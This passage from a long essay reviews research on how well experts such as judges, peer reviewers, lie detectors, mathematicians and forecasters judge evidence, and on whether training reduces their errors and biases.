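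Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that philosophers have a real advantage in some cases, but that only an experiment can show which ones. This seems reasonable, though there is little evidence for any particular advantage. Anyone who wants to rely on expert moral judgement would need to test the experts on the kind of question at issue.

Another commenter asked whether reactions to short written dilemmas tell us anything about real-life behaviour. Wiegmann cited research by Kathryn Francis in which people were, surprisingly, more willing to sacrifice a life in virtual reality than in written dilemmas. The philosopher Alastair Norcross answered that behaviour is also a poor guide to moral belief, since people often do things they think are wrong. The doubt matters less for people whose job is to assess written material, such as referees or raters of chatbot replies, although few of the texts they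 assess resemble a trolley problem.

### Court judges

Judges decide real disputes, and the law tells them which facts to ignore. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) tested 167 US federal magistrate judges, who handle many of the early stages of cases. All five biases they looked for, including framing effects, anchoring and hindsight bias, significantly affected the judges' decisions. Anchoring is the pull of an irrelevant starting number on a later estimate. Hindsight bias makes a past event seem more predictable than it was.

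The judges did seem somewhat less prone than laypeople to framing effects and to the inverse fallacy, the mistake that leads many people to give the investor's project an 80% chance of success. As with the philosophers, the comparison can't show whether professional experience caused the difference.

Judges regularly have to disregard things they know. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, tested how well they do this with 265 sitting judges at five conferences. The groups averaged from about 7 to 14 years on the bench. For each imaginary case, some judges read only the admissible evidence, while others also read something they were legally required to ignore. Since the admissible evidence was the same, both sets of judges should have reached similar verdicts.

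| What the judges had to ignore | Did it influence their decisions? |
|---|---|
| A demand that one side made in settlement talks | Yes |
| A private conversation between a lawyer and client | Yes |
| The sexual history of an alleged rape victim | Yes |
| The criminal record of a person bringing a lawsuit | Yes |
| Information the government had promised not to use at sentencing | Yes |
| A confession that police obtained after a suspect asked for a lawyer | No |
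| What a search found, when deciding whether police had good grounds for it | No |

The settlement case tested anchoring. If an injured person demands a large sum in private settlement talks, that number may affect a judge who later decides how much the injury is worth. Inadmissible information influenced judges even when the researchers reminded them to ignore it, or when the judges themselves had excluded it.

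A verdict influenced in this way breaks the rules, but it isn't necessarily less accurate. The law excludes some evidence because it is likely to mislead. It excludes other evidence, such as private conversations with a lawyer, to protect other interests, even though that evidence may help establish the truth. A judge who uses such a conversation may reach the right conclusion about what happened while treating the client unlawfully. These experiments therefore show that judges have trouble following an instruction to ignore something, but not necessarily that they misjudge the facts.

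The design of the cases also affected what the researchers could detect. In an early version of the rape case, 4 of 33 judges convicted without the sexual history and 1 of 33 convicted with it. So few judges convicted without the history that there was little room for it to reduce convictions. Wistrich and colleagues added evidence of guilt and repeated the test with judges in Arizona.

The two apparent successes also need to be interpreted with caution. According to the blog post *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations* (2011), 17.7% of judges convicted without hearing about the confession and 20.7% after hearing about it. Only the Arizona judges, about 100 people, received this case. With groups that small, the result is compatible with no effect or with a rise in the conviction rate of ten percentage points or more.

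The search case tested for hindsight bias, because finding drugs in a car can make an earlier suspicion look better founded than it was. About 70 judges answered a version with an ambiguous question, and only about 25 answered the corrected version. This is limited evidence that judges are good at setting aside the result of a search, though they may well be.

Wistrich and colleagues didn't give their cases to laypeople, so their study can't show whether judges ignore information better than jurors do. They describe an earlier experiment by Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos that did compare the two. Judges and ordinary adults learned that a defendant had made safety improvements after an accident, and that a court had ruled this evidence inadmissible. The evidence influenced both groups by similar amounts. However, the experiment covered only one kind of evidence, and the judges had not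 made the ruling themselves, whereas in court they usually would.

In *Blinking on the Bench*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007) propose that such findings arise because judges usually decide by intuition and only sometimes correct themselves by careful thought. They gave trial judges the Cognitive Reflection Test and a set of legal problems, and concluded that judges commonly rely on intuition in both. Their suggested remedies include more time, written opinions, training with feedback, and checklists. Judges currently get little correction from higher courts. The paper cites an estimate that appeal courts reversed the outcome of a trial in only about a quarter of 1% of federal cases filed between 1987 and 1995.

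## Can people be trained to detect lies and flaws in other people's work?

A judgement about whether a witness lied is either right or wrong, whereas nobody knows exactly how much a court should award for a broken leg. Experimenters can score judgements of written work just as clearly by planting errors in a research paper or a proof and counting how many each reader finds.

### Sensitivity and criterion

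Accuracy on these tasks depends on two quantities, and training can change either. Sensitivity is how well a judge tells good items from bad ones. The criterion is how readily the judge says "bad". It corresponds to the threshold in the signal detection model that psychologists apply to belief bias.

Suppose a judge hears 100 lies and 100 true statements before a course on lie detection, and the same number afterwards.

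| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Lies caught | 47 | 60 |
| Honest people accused | 39 | 52 |
| Honest people believed | 61 | 48 |
| Correct judgements out of 200 | 108 | 108 |

The judge now catches 13 more lies but accuses 13 more honest people, so accuracy stays at 54%. A trainer who tested the judge only on lies would have seen accuracy rise from 47% to 60%.

The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of lies the judge catches and F is the share of honest people the judge accuses. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0, while someone who catches 84% of lies and accuses 16% of honest people has a d′ of about 2. The judge in the table has a d′ of 0.20 both before and after the course. The criterion is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], which is positive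 for people who are reluctant to say "lie". The judge's criterion falls from 0.18 to −0.15, so the course has made the judge readier to say "lie" but no better at telling lies from truth.

More suspicion is sometimes useful. An airport guard, for example, should be willing to search many harmless bags to find one weapon. But an employer could get the same result by telling the guard to search more bags, without paying for a course.

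### Training people to detect lies

The judge's scores before the course are the real averages for untrained people. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 people who judged statements as they heard or saw them, without special aids. On average, people were right 54% of the time, a little better than guessing. They leaned towards believing the statements, so they recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

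Job experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) cites an earlier review in which professionals such as police officers averaged 55.5% accuracy and other people 54.2%. It also cites work by Meissner and Kassin suggesting that investigators with training or experience call more people liars but are no better at telling who is lying. That result comes from only a handful of studies, and other researchers have not found that these investigators are more suspicious.

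Hauch and colleagues combined 30 studies that each compared a trained group with an untrained one. The studies had 3,614 participants in total, most of them students. Training raised accuracy by an average of 0.33 of a standard deviation, but the gain depended on what the training covered.

| Content of the training | Studies | Gain in accuracy (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy feedback | 4 | 0.19 |
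| Cues in body language or voice | 10 | 0.28 |
| A combination of approaches | 9 | 0.34 |
| Cues in what the person says | 7 | 0.65 |

In Bond and DePaulo's figures, average accuracy is 54%, which is 4 percentage points, or about 0.4 of a standard deviation, above chance. One standard deviation is therefore roughly 10 points. If people in the training studies varied by a similar amount, the average course raised accuracy from 54% to about 57%, and courses on what people say, the most effective kind, raised it to about 60%.

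Body language is a poor basis for training people to detect lies because liars and honest people behave so similarly. Liars move their hands only slightly less on average, for instance. Some courses even taught that liars show more of a behaviour that later reviews found they show less. The content of a statement is somewhat more informative, since people telling the truth tend to give more detail and more often admit that they have forgotten something.

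Accuracy feedback may help mainly by making people more careful. In five studies, researchers gave participants false feedback or taught them made-up cues. The average gain was 0.15, which could easily be due to chance but is close to the 0.19 from genuine feedback. In the more recent *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues randomly assigned 90 people to a course on fleeting facial expressions, a bogus course or no course. Those who took the facial expressions course did no better than the others, though each person judged only five videos.

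Only 11 of the 30 studies in the review by Hauch and colleagues reported accuracy separately for lies and truths. In those studies, training improved accuracy on lies by 0.42 standard deviations and on truths by 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. Courses that taught the signs of lying improved accuracy on lies by 0.55 standard deviations and left accuracy on truths almost unchanged. Courses that taught the signs of honesty improved accuracy on truths by 0.78 and on lies by 0.25, though the gain on lies was barely distinguishable from zero.

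Part of the benefit therefore looks like a change of criterion in whichever direction the course encouraged. But a change of criterion alone would have made people worse at recognising the other kind of statement. On average they got no worse, so they probably gained some sensitivity too. In three of the 11 studies, however, trained people became significantly worse at recognising the truth.

The large gain from studying what people say is also less certain than the table suggests. Five of those seven studies taught signs of honesty, and no other kind of course did, so the effects of the training's content and its purpose can't be separated. Four of them came from the research group of Siegfried Sporer, one of the review's authors. Published studies also reported larger gains than unpublished ones (0.37 against 0.20). Length seems to matter too, since sessions of 20 minutes or less had no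 measurable effect, while longer ones produced gains of 0.4 to 0.5.

### Errors planted in research papers

Peer reviewers look for flaws in scientific papers. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, tested 609 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. They inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of medical trials. All the reviewers assessed the first paper. One group then attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-taught package based on the same materials, and a third had no training. The second paper went out two to three months after the training, and the third about six months later.

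On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors. The table shows how many they found afterwards.

| | No training | Self-taught package | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper | 2.13 | 3.14 | 2.96 |
| Third paper | 2.71 | 3.37 | 3.18 |

On the second paper, trained reviewers found up to one more major error than untrained ones. They still missed about two-thirds of the errors, while untrained reviewers missed about three-quarters. About four in five of those who took the training expected their reviews to improve, so their impressions would have been a poor guide to how much they still missed.

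The residual error rate may overstate how often reviewers were unable to see a flaw. Some may have stopped looking once they had found enough to recommend rejection, which is sensible when advising an editor. But a judge who stops at the first serious flaw gives the author an incomplete list of flaws to correct.

By the third paper, the differences between the groups were no longer significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for earlier scores and multiple comparisons. However, Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of ten trials, reports that trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7, a difference whose margin of error excludes zero. These figures come from a single trial and match the *BMJ* results for the third paper so closely that they are almost certainly the same data with the two trained groups combined.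 They suggest that a gain of about half an error lasted, but they aren't a second confirmation of it.

Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the untrained group. On the third paper, the figures were 91% and 74%. Every paper deserved rejection, so the extra rejections were correct. The experiment can't show what trained reviewers would have done with a sound paper, or how many of their other criticisms were unfounded.

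Researchers did count false alarms when they compared the usual peer review at journals with trained early-career reviewers who used COBPeer, an online checklist for reports of medical trials.

| Problem in the report | Method | Problems caught | Sound items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reporting | Usual review | 20% | 23% |
| Incomplete reporting | Checklist | 86% | 39% |
| Switched main outcome | Usual review | 11% | 2% |
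| Switched main outcome | Checklist | 61% | 23% |

For incomplete reporting, d′ rises from about zero to 1.4, so the checklist group was much better at telling complete reports from incomplete ones. For switched outcomes, where a trial's main measure of success is not the one its researchers originally chose, d′ rises only from about 0.8 to 1.0, and most of the extra catches seem to come from the checklist group being more willing to object. The second estimate is imprecise because few reports had a switched outcome. The two groups also contained different people, which may explain some of the difference.

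Reviewers tend to miss the same kinds of errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) re-examined the *BMJ* data in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* and found that reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. In each paper, more than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection found it, compared with fewer than 40% of the rest. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors concerning the context of the study. An editor who sent a paper to three reviewers instead of one might therefore receive three reports of the same fault.

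A paper's result also affects how hard reviewers look for errors. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment by Emerson and colleagues, who sent each of 210 reviewers one of two versions of a paper that differed only in whether the treatment had worked. Reviewers found more errors in the version where the treatment made no difference, and rated the identical methods higher in the version where it worked. As with belief bias, people examined an argument more critically when they liked its conclusion less.

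Longer training might help more than a one-day course. Schroter and colleagues mention observational research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews, though people who choose such training may already have been more careful. Milder interventions look unpromising. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled trials of workshops, mentoring and feedback from editors, and found no overall effect on review quality, although results varied widely. Those trials mostly relied on editors' ratings of the reviews, which may not reflect how many errors the reviewers caught.

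### Mathematical proofs

A proof, like the argument about whales, can consist entirely of true statements and still fail, because each step must also follow from earlier steps or accepted facts. In *Proof Validation in Real Analysis*, Lara Alcock and Keith Weber (2005) asked 13 undergraduates to judge an argument that the square root of n grows without limit as n increases. The argument was a proof that each term in the sequence √1, √2, √3 and so on is larger than the one before, followed by the conclusion that the sequence must therefore go to infinity.

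The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the sequence ½, ⅔, ¾ and so on also increases at every step yet never reaches 1. Six of the 13 students rejected the proof, only two of them for a legitimate mathematical reason. When the researchers asked whether the last line followed from the lines before it, ten rejected the proof. Most of the students knew enough to see the gap but had not thought to look for it.

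John and Annie Selden found something similar in 2003, when eight undergraduates judged four attempted proofs of a fact about multiples of three. At first their verdicts were right about half the time, no better than guessing. By the end of an interview in which they reread and discussed the arguments, they were right about 80% of the time, without being taught anything. Both studies are very small, and an interviewer who keeps asking about a proof may lead students to suspect a flaw.

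Training can direct students' attention to the links between steps in a proof. Inglis and Alcock (2012) tracked the eye movements of undergraduates and mathematicians reading proofs. The mathematicians moved back and forth between lines more often, which suggests they were checking how one line supports another. In *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014) gave students a short booklet that taught them to explain each line to themselves in terms of earlier ones. Fifteen minutes with the booklet improved their understanding of a proof, and the benefit lasted to a later test. The experiments measured how well students understood correct proofs, so they don't show whether the training also helps students find flaws.

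Experts don't always agree on what counts as a flaw. Inglis, Mejía-Ramos, Weber and Alcock (2013) showed a short argument from undergraduate calculus to 109 research mathematicians, who disagreed substantially about whether it was a valid proof. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians. Most who accepted it still did so after reading an objection raised by other mathematicians. The researchers concluded that mathematicians don't share a single standard of validity. If so, some apparent errors in judging proofs are disagreements about how much an author may leave out, and training couldn't remove them unless the trainers first chose a standard.

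### Naming the flaw in expert-level arguments

Four of the six students who rejected the proof about square roots gave a poor reason, but a test that counts only verdicts would give them full credit. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of difficult questions and long solutions that lets researchers test both the ability to recognise a flawed solution and the ability to identify the flaw. Experts marked each solution as correct or flawed and, for most of the flawed ones, recorded where the error was or what was wrong. The questions cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, an artificial language with a strict grammar.

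One clinician who had not seen the annotations judged 222 solutions to medical questions and named the right error in only 34% of the flawed ones. The clinician's verdicts had an F1 score of 0.55, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of accepted solutions that are correct with the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts. Accepting all 222 solutions would have scored about 0.44. Recchia and colleagues tested AI systems released in 2024 or 2025, and the best one scored 0.94 and named the right error 80% of the time.

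The programming questions show that flaws in an argument are harder to identify when its conclusion is correct. Experts read arguments about whether a computer program worked. They identified what was wrong with an argument 60% of the time when it reached the wrong verdict on the program, but 26% of the time when it reached the right verdict for a wrong reason. The best AI system also did much worse on the second kind of argument, at 40%. The students who accepted the proof about square roots made the same kind of mistake. A judge who rewards such arguments rewards bad reasoning, even though every verdict is correct.

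These percentages probably understate how well the experts could spot flaws. An answer counted as right only if an AI system judged that it matched the problem another expert had described. Two people can describe the same mistake differently, or choose different mistakes in an argument that has several. To estimate how often such mismatches occur on the science and mathematics questions, Recchia and colleagues gave an AI system both the correct and the flawed solution and asked it for the first error. It agreed with the annotations 79% of the time in science and 91% in mathematics, so some disagreement about the error remained even when the correct solution was available.

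Experts did better on some of the other sets. On surgery questions, a majority vote of three clinicians identified the right error in 85% of flawed sentences. Those clinicians judged solutions one sentence at a time, which narrows the search, so the result doesn't show that three clinicians are that much better than one. Recchia and colleagues didn't train any of their experts, and few people have taken these tests. For now, the collection is most useful for measuring residual error on hard material, rather than on the puzzles that earlier experiments mostly used.

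### When flaws are rare

Of the 222 medical solutions, 160 were flawed. In most real checking, the work comes from competent people or systems, and serious flaws are uncommon. Research on visual search suggests that people miss a larger share of flaws when flaws are rare.

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

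The cause appears to be a change of criterion. Later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), found that people who rarely see a target become more reluctant to report one but remain about as sensitive. This reluctance reduces the total number of mistakes. If half the items are flawed, a judge with a d′ of 2 makes the fewest mistakes by using a criterion that misses 16% of the flaws and wrongly flags 16% of the sound items. If 1% are flawed, the same criterion would wrongly flag about 16 sound items for every flawed item in the set. The judge would then make the fewest mistakes by flagging almost nothing, and would miss about 90% of the flaws. Overall accuracy would be 99%, so training or paying the judge for accuracy would encourage those misses.

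Professional experience doesn't remove the effect. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones into a hospital's routine screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

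Letting people correct their last answer is a less reliable remedy for missing rare targets than it first seemed. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) argued that people miss these targets partly because they get used to pressing the "nothing there" button and press it too soon. In their experiment, allowing corrections removed the effect. But Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people searching more complicated images, like those from baggage scanners, still missed many rare targets when they could correct themselves.

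In the 2007 experiments, several attempts to persuade people to adopt a better criterion failed, but a brief burst of practice worked. During the practice, targets were common and people learned after every picture whether they had been right. They then kept the better criterion through a longer stretch in which targets were rare and they had no feedback. An editor could try this with referees by occasionally sending them a batch of papers with planted errors and telling them what they had missed. But the evidence comes from people searching pictures, and finding a gap in an argument may depend more on noticing it than on being willing to report it.

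## Which training has reduced bias, and does the gain last and transfer?

Most of the successful lessons so far have dealt with one kind of problem. For instance, a short explanation helps people solve the bat-and-ball problem, and a two-hour course teaches them to turn percentages into counts. Some researchers have tried to reduce several biases at once, or to improve people's judgement on any question about world events.

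A good result from such training means more if the test problems differ from the training problems and people don't know they are being tested. Someone fresh from a lesson on bias will look out for trick questions. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) reports that early programmes reliably improved reasoning in specific areas, but the improvement often failed to carry over to new problems unless the training was extensive or people knew about the test.

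### Games and videos

The experiments in *Debiasing Decisions* had funding from IARPA, an agency that sponsors research for US intelligence. The first targeted three biases:

- Bias blind spot, or thinking yourself less biased than your peers.
- Confirmation bias, or seeking and interpreting evidence in ways that support what you already believe.
- The fundamental attribution error, or blaming people's character for behaviour that their situation explains.

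The second experiment targeted anchoring, social projection (assuming others think and feel as you do) and over-reliance on representativeness. People rely on representativeness when they judge how likely something is by how typical it looks, as many did with Linda the bank teller.

In each experiment, about 240 people in Pittsburgh were randomly assigned to watch a 30-minute video or play a computer game for about an hour. The videos defined the biases, gave examples and suggested ways to avoid them. In the first game, players searched for a missing neighbour and had to make decisions on limited evidence. After each level, players learned how biased their decisions had been and did practice problems with immediate feedback.

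Everyone took a test before the training, another straight after it and a third online 8 or 12 weeks later. Scores ran from 0 (no biased answers) to 100 (all answers biased). The table shows how far scores fell from the first test.

| Training | Straight after | 8 or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, game | 46% | 35% |
| First experiment, video | 19% | 20% |
| Second experiment, game | 32% | 24% |
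| Second experiment, video | 26% | 19% |

By the usual standards, the first video had a medium effect overall and the other three courses had large effects. The first game's immediate effect was 1.68 standard deviations, more than six times the average that Swaryandini and colleagues found for training students. But more than half the original bias remained immediately after the game, and people still had about 65% to 81% of it at the final tests.

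There was no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test twice. Practice has little effect on other errors of this kind, so it probably explains little of the gain. It can't explain why the game did better than the video in the first experiment, since both groups took the same tests.

The gains also spread beyond the problems that the first game taught. Its players practised three kinds of problem about confirmation bias, and the tests included three other kinds that they had not practised. Straight after the game, bias fell by about 0.8 of a standard deviation on both sets. Two months later, the reduction was 0.24 on the practised kinds and 0.65 on the others. After adjusting for earlier scores, this difference was not significant, so it does not show that practice made the gains fade faster. The results are good evidence that players had learned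 more than the answers to the problems they practised.

However, participants knew the tests were about judgement, and the desired answer to some questions was easy to guess. Someone who has just learned that most people underestimate their own bias can score better on the blind-spot questions simply by giving a more modest answer.

Being able to recognise a bias did not ensure that people avoided it. In the first experiment, people who watched the video were better at naming biases in written examples than those who played the game (69 out of 100 against 59), but the players gave less biased answers. Morewedge and colleagues suggest that personal feedback and practice explain the players' advantage, though the game also took twice as long as the video.

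### A test that nobody announced

Sellier and colleagues tested the first game on graduate students at the HEC Paris business school without telling them about the test. The school offered the game as free training in managerial decision-making. In a separate class with different staff, the students worked on a business case about a motor-racing team. By then, some had played the game and others had not.

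The students had to decide whether the team should race on a cold day, in a case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Racing promised good rewards unless the engine failed. One graph showed the temperatures at which the engine had failed in the past, and seemed inconclusive by itself. A second graph showed the temperatures of the races without a failure. Together, the graphs showed that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold, so withdrawing was clearly the better choice.

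Of the 108 untrained students, 72.2% mistakenly chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 trained students, so the trained students were about 19% less likely to make this mistake. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* gave the figure as 29% in the abstract printed in 2019, but the abstract now on the journal's page gives 19%, which matches the results.

This is a demanding test of transfer because the game is about fraud at a drug company and teaches people about confirmation bias partly through Wason's selection task, which looks nothing like a decision about a race. The students' written reasons also suggest that trained students sought less support for their first idea, but most of them still got the case wrong.

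The evidence that training caused the improvement is weaker than in a randomised trial, because students chose when to play. Those who signed up early may have been more careful, and the untrained group included 22 students who never turned up for their session. Trained students scored slightly higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, but those scores didn't predict who would race, and the effect of training remained significant after adjusting for them and for grades. Among the 94 students who played within three days of the case, before or after, 48% of the trained group chose to race compared with 73% of the untrained. Students whose sessions fell close together probably differed less in motivation, which makes self-selection a less likely explanation.

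It is harder to tell how long the benefit lasted. Among students who had played up to 11 days earlier, 56.8% raced, compared with 63.2% of those who had played six or seven weeks earlier. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between these groups. But only 57 students had the longer gap, and in a simple comparison, the difference between their 63.2% and the untrained group's 72.2% could easily be due to chance. In PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making*, the researchers point out that this is a single field experiment and that others need to repeat it in different areas.

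### Forecasting world events

Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues tested training on a much larger scale in the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament that IARPA began in 2011. Participants estimated the probability of events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office as Italy's prime minister before January 2012, and could update their estimates until each question closed.

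*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments from the tournament's first two years. Some forecasters, chosen at random, took a lesson in probability that lasted about 45 minutes. It taught them to start from a reference class, a set of similar past events. For a question about Berlusconi, they might start with how often prime ministers in similar trouble had fallen within a few months. The lesson also taught them to average estimates from polls, models and experts, to extend trends, and to avoid overconfidence, confirmation bias and base-rate neglect.

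The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened for each outcome. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance of happening, and so a 10% chance of not happening, scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% gives 0.5.

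In the second year, the project also put the top 2% of first-year forecasters, 60 people, into elite teams and called them superforecasters. The table gives average scores from that year at three points while a question was open.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Individuals, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
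| Ordinary teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary teams, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training lowered the score by about 8% for people working alone. Working in a team lowered it by 17% to 38%, although part of this may have come from instruction, since the project taught teams how to weigh evidence and criticise one another's forecasts. Within teams, the probability lesson made little consistent difference. Superforecasters' scores were roughly half those of untrained individuals early on and about a quarter in the last week.

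The superforecasters' results reflect selection, good teammates and hard work. They averaged 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that they did not fall back towards the average in either of two years, as they would have if their success had been only luck. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) finds that the best forecasters reasoned better from patterns, knew more about politics, were more open-minded, and had more training and better teams. Selecting such people doesn't remove anyone's errors. It also depends on ground truth, since the project needed a year of questions with known outcomes before it could pick its top 2%.

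The benefit of the lesson lasted through a forecasting season of eight to ten months, though people could reread the material at any time. The project ran for four seasons and revised the training each year. Trained individual forecasters scored 6% to 12% better than untrained ones. Having taken part the year before made no significant difference, which again suggests that people learn little from experience alone.

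The forecasts concerned real events that the lesson hadn't covered, so the training carried over to new subjects. It didn't have to carry over to a new task, because the lesson had taught forecasting. The forecasters also knew that the project was scoring them, and could see their own scores and the leaders' scores.

It is hard to tell how much error remained, because some events surprise everybody and even perfect judgement would not score zero. In December 2011, for example, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which settled a forecasting question about lethal clashes at sea. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained individuals, but a low probability may have been the sensible forecast.

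When forecasters said they were 100% certain in the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time. Trained people were less overconfident than untrained people, but still overconfident.

### Less bias or less scatter?

The project's training aimed to correct biases, but it may have worked mainly by reducing random error, or noise. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that separates improvements in forecasting into less bias, better information and less noise. Ville Satopää described the early results before the paper came out, in a passage quoted on the blog Commoncog. He said that training, teams and selection all reduced noise, but only teams seemed to reduce bias. He concluded that the improvements were "overwhelmingly the result of noise reduction".

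Training may still have changed people's reasoning. Someone who ignores base rates may put the probability too high on one question and too low on the next. Over many questions, these mistakes can look random even if they all have the same cause.

The distinction matters to anyone who combines several people's verdicts. Averaging already reduces scatter, so training that mainly reduces scatter will help a lone judge more than a panel. The project did beat the simple average of the crowd, and Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, credit its training, its teams and prediction markets, its selection of top forecasters and its methods of combining forecasts. Since the gain came from all of these together, it doesn't show how much training would add to a large panel.

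### Typical gains, and how long they last

Games and forecasting lessons are among the most successful kinds of training, so they are a poor guide to what an ordinary course achieves. The review by Swaryandini and colleagues is a better guide. It found 54 randomised trials of debiasing in education, with 10,941 participants. The average gain was 0.26 of a standard deviation, which means a typical trained student would do better than about 60% of untrained students, compared with 50% if training had no benefit.

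Even this could be too optimistic if researchers tend not to publish trials that fail. In the review of lie-detection training, published studies reported nearly twice the gain of unpublished ones. If research on debiasing has a similar gap, the true average is below 0.26. Morewedge and colleagues took some precautions against selective reporting. They told their sponsor in advance how many people they would test, and independent analysts confirmed their results.

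Few trials test for lasting effects, and even fewer test for transfer. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, a review published by the Dutch research organisation TNO, found only six suitable studies among 40 abstracts. Some found benefits up to 12 months after training. Only one examined transfer, and it relied on self-reports. Half the participants said the training had affected their decisions in daily life, but people can believe this without deciding any better. The review concludes that the evidence is too limited to recommend such training to policymakers. Later searches found more studies of retention, mostly on games and videos, but still hardly any on transfer.

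More recent studies of professionals and of longer courses are encouraging. A single training session reduced confirmation bias among students and among analysts who assess national risks such as pandemics and floods. The analysts were less biased than the students before the training, so professional experience and training may both reduce this bias.

Bishop et al. (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning*, studied a training programme that ran through a one-semester class. Students practised recognising when a rule applied in situations where people often fail to apply it. The statistically trained students who misjudged Linda seem to have lacked this skill. Students who took the programme showed less bias on four of the five rules than students in other philosophy classes. The differences were large, at more than 0.8 of a standard deviation, and lasted unusually long,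 up to 16 months. However, the students in the two kinds of class may have differed in other ways.

The training succeeded in general, but a semester of it did not reduce the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely on the next toss of a fair coin. Another way of teaching the rule might work.

### How a large average gain can hide a stubborn error

Suppose a test has equal numbers of two kinds of question, and judges get 80% of each kind wrong before training. Afterwards they get 45% wrong overall, a reduction of about 44%, close to the best result for the games. They could have improved equally on both kinds, or much more on one than the other.

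| | Before training | After an even gain | After an uneven gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, first kind | 80% | 45% | 10% |
| Wrong answers, second kind | 80% | 45% | 80% |
| Wrong answers overall | 80% | 45% | 45% |
| Correct verdicts by 101 judges voting independently | About 0% | About 84% | About 50% |

Adding judges would bring the panel close to perfect after the even gain but wouldn't help after the uneven one. The two courses would look equally good in a study that reported only the overall score.

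Training that works often reduces some biases more than others. Twelve weeks after the second video, its effect on over-reliance on representativeness was still 1.09 standard deviations, but its effect on social projection had shrunk to 0.14, so the average reduction of 19% describes neither bias well.

Training can also help some people much more than others. Suppose half the judges now get 10% of each kind of question wrong and the other half still get 80% wrong. The overall error rate is again 45%, but this time a large panel would usually reach the right verdict. An organisation could also test its judges on questions with known answers and keep the better half, but this wouldn't help if everyone failed on the same kind of question.

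## Why would an error survive repeated correction?

People who played the most effective debiasing game still had more than half of their original bias, and many of the students in California still ignored the base rate after 200 rounds of results.

People may keep making an error because they never find out about it, or because they have the evidence but don't look at it. The correct explanation may never have occurred to them, or a wrong answer may come to mind too easily. They may also be unable to tell what has influenced them. The reason affects which training is likely to work. Better records, for example, would help someone who never hears about their mistakes, but not someone who never reads the records.

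### Experience that hides mistakes

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied how expert intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters whose intuition was very good. They began a joint project expecting to disagree, but mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they conclude that people develop skilled intuition only when there are valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with the outcome, and enough opportunity to learn them.

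Some nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. When researchers asked them about specific cases, they described a range of signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Share traders, by contrast, have few valid cues to learn, because if public information reliably predicted the price of a share, the price would already reflect it.

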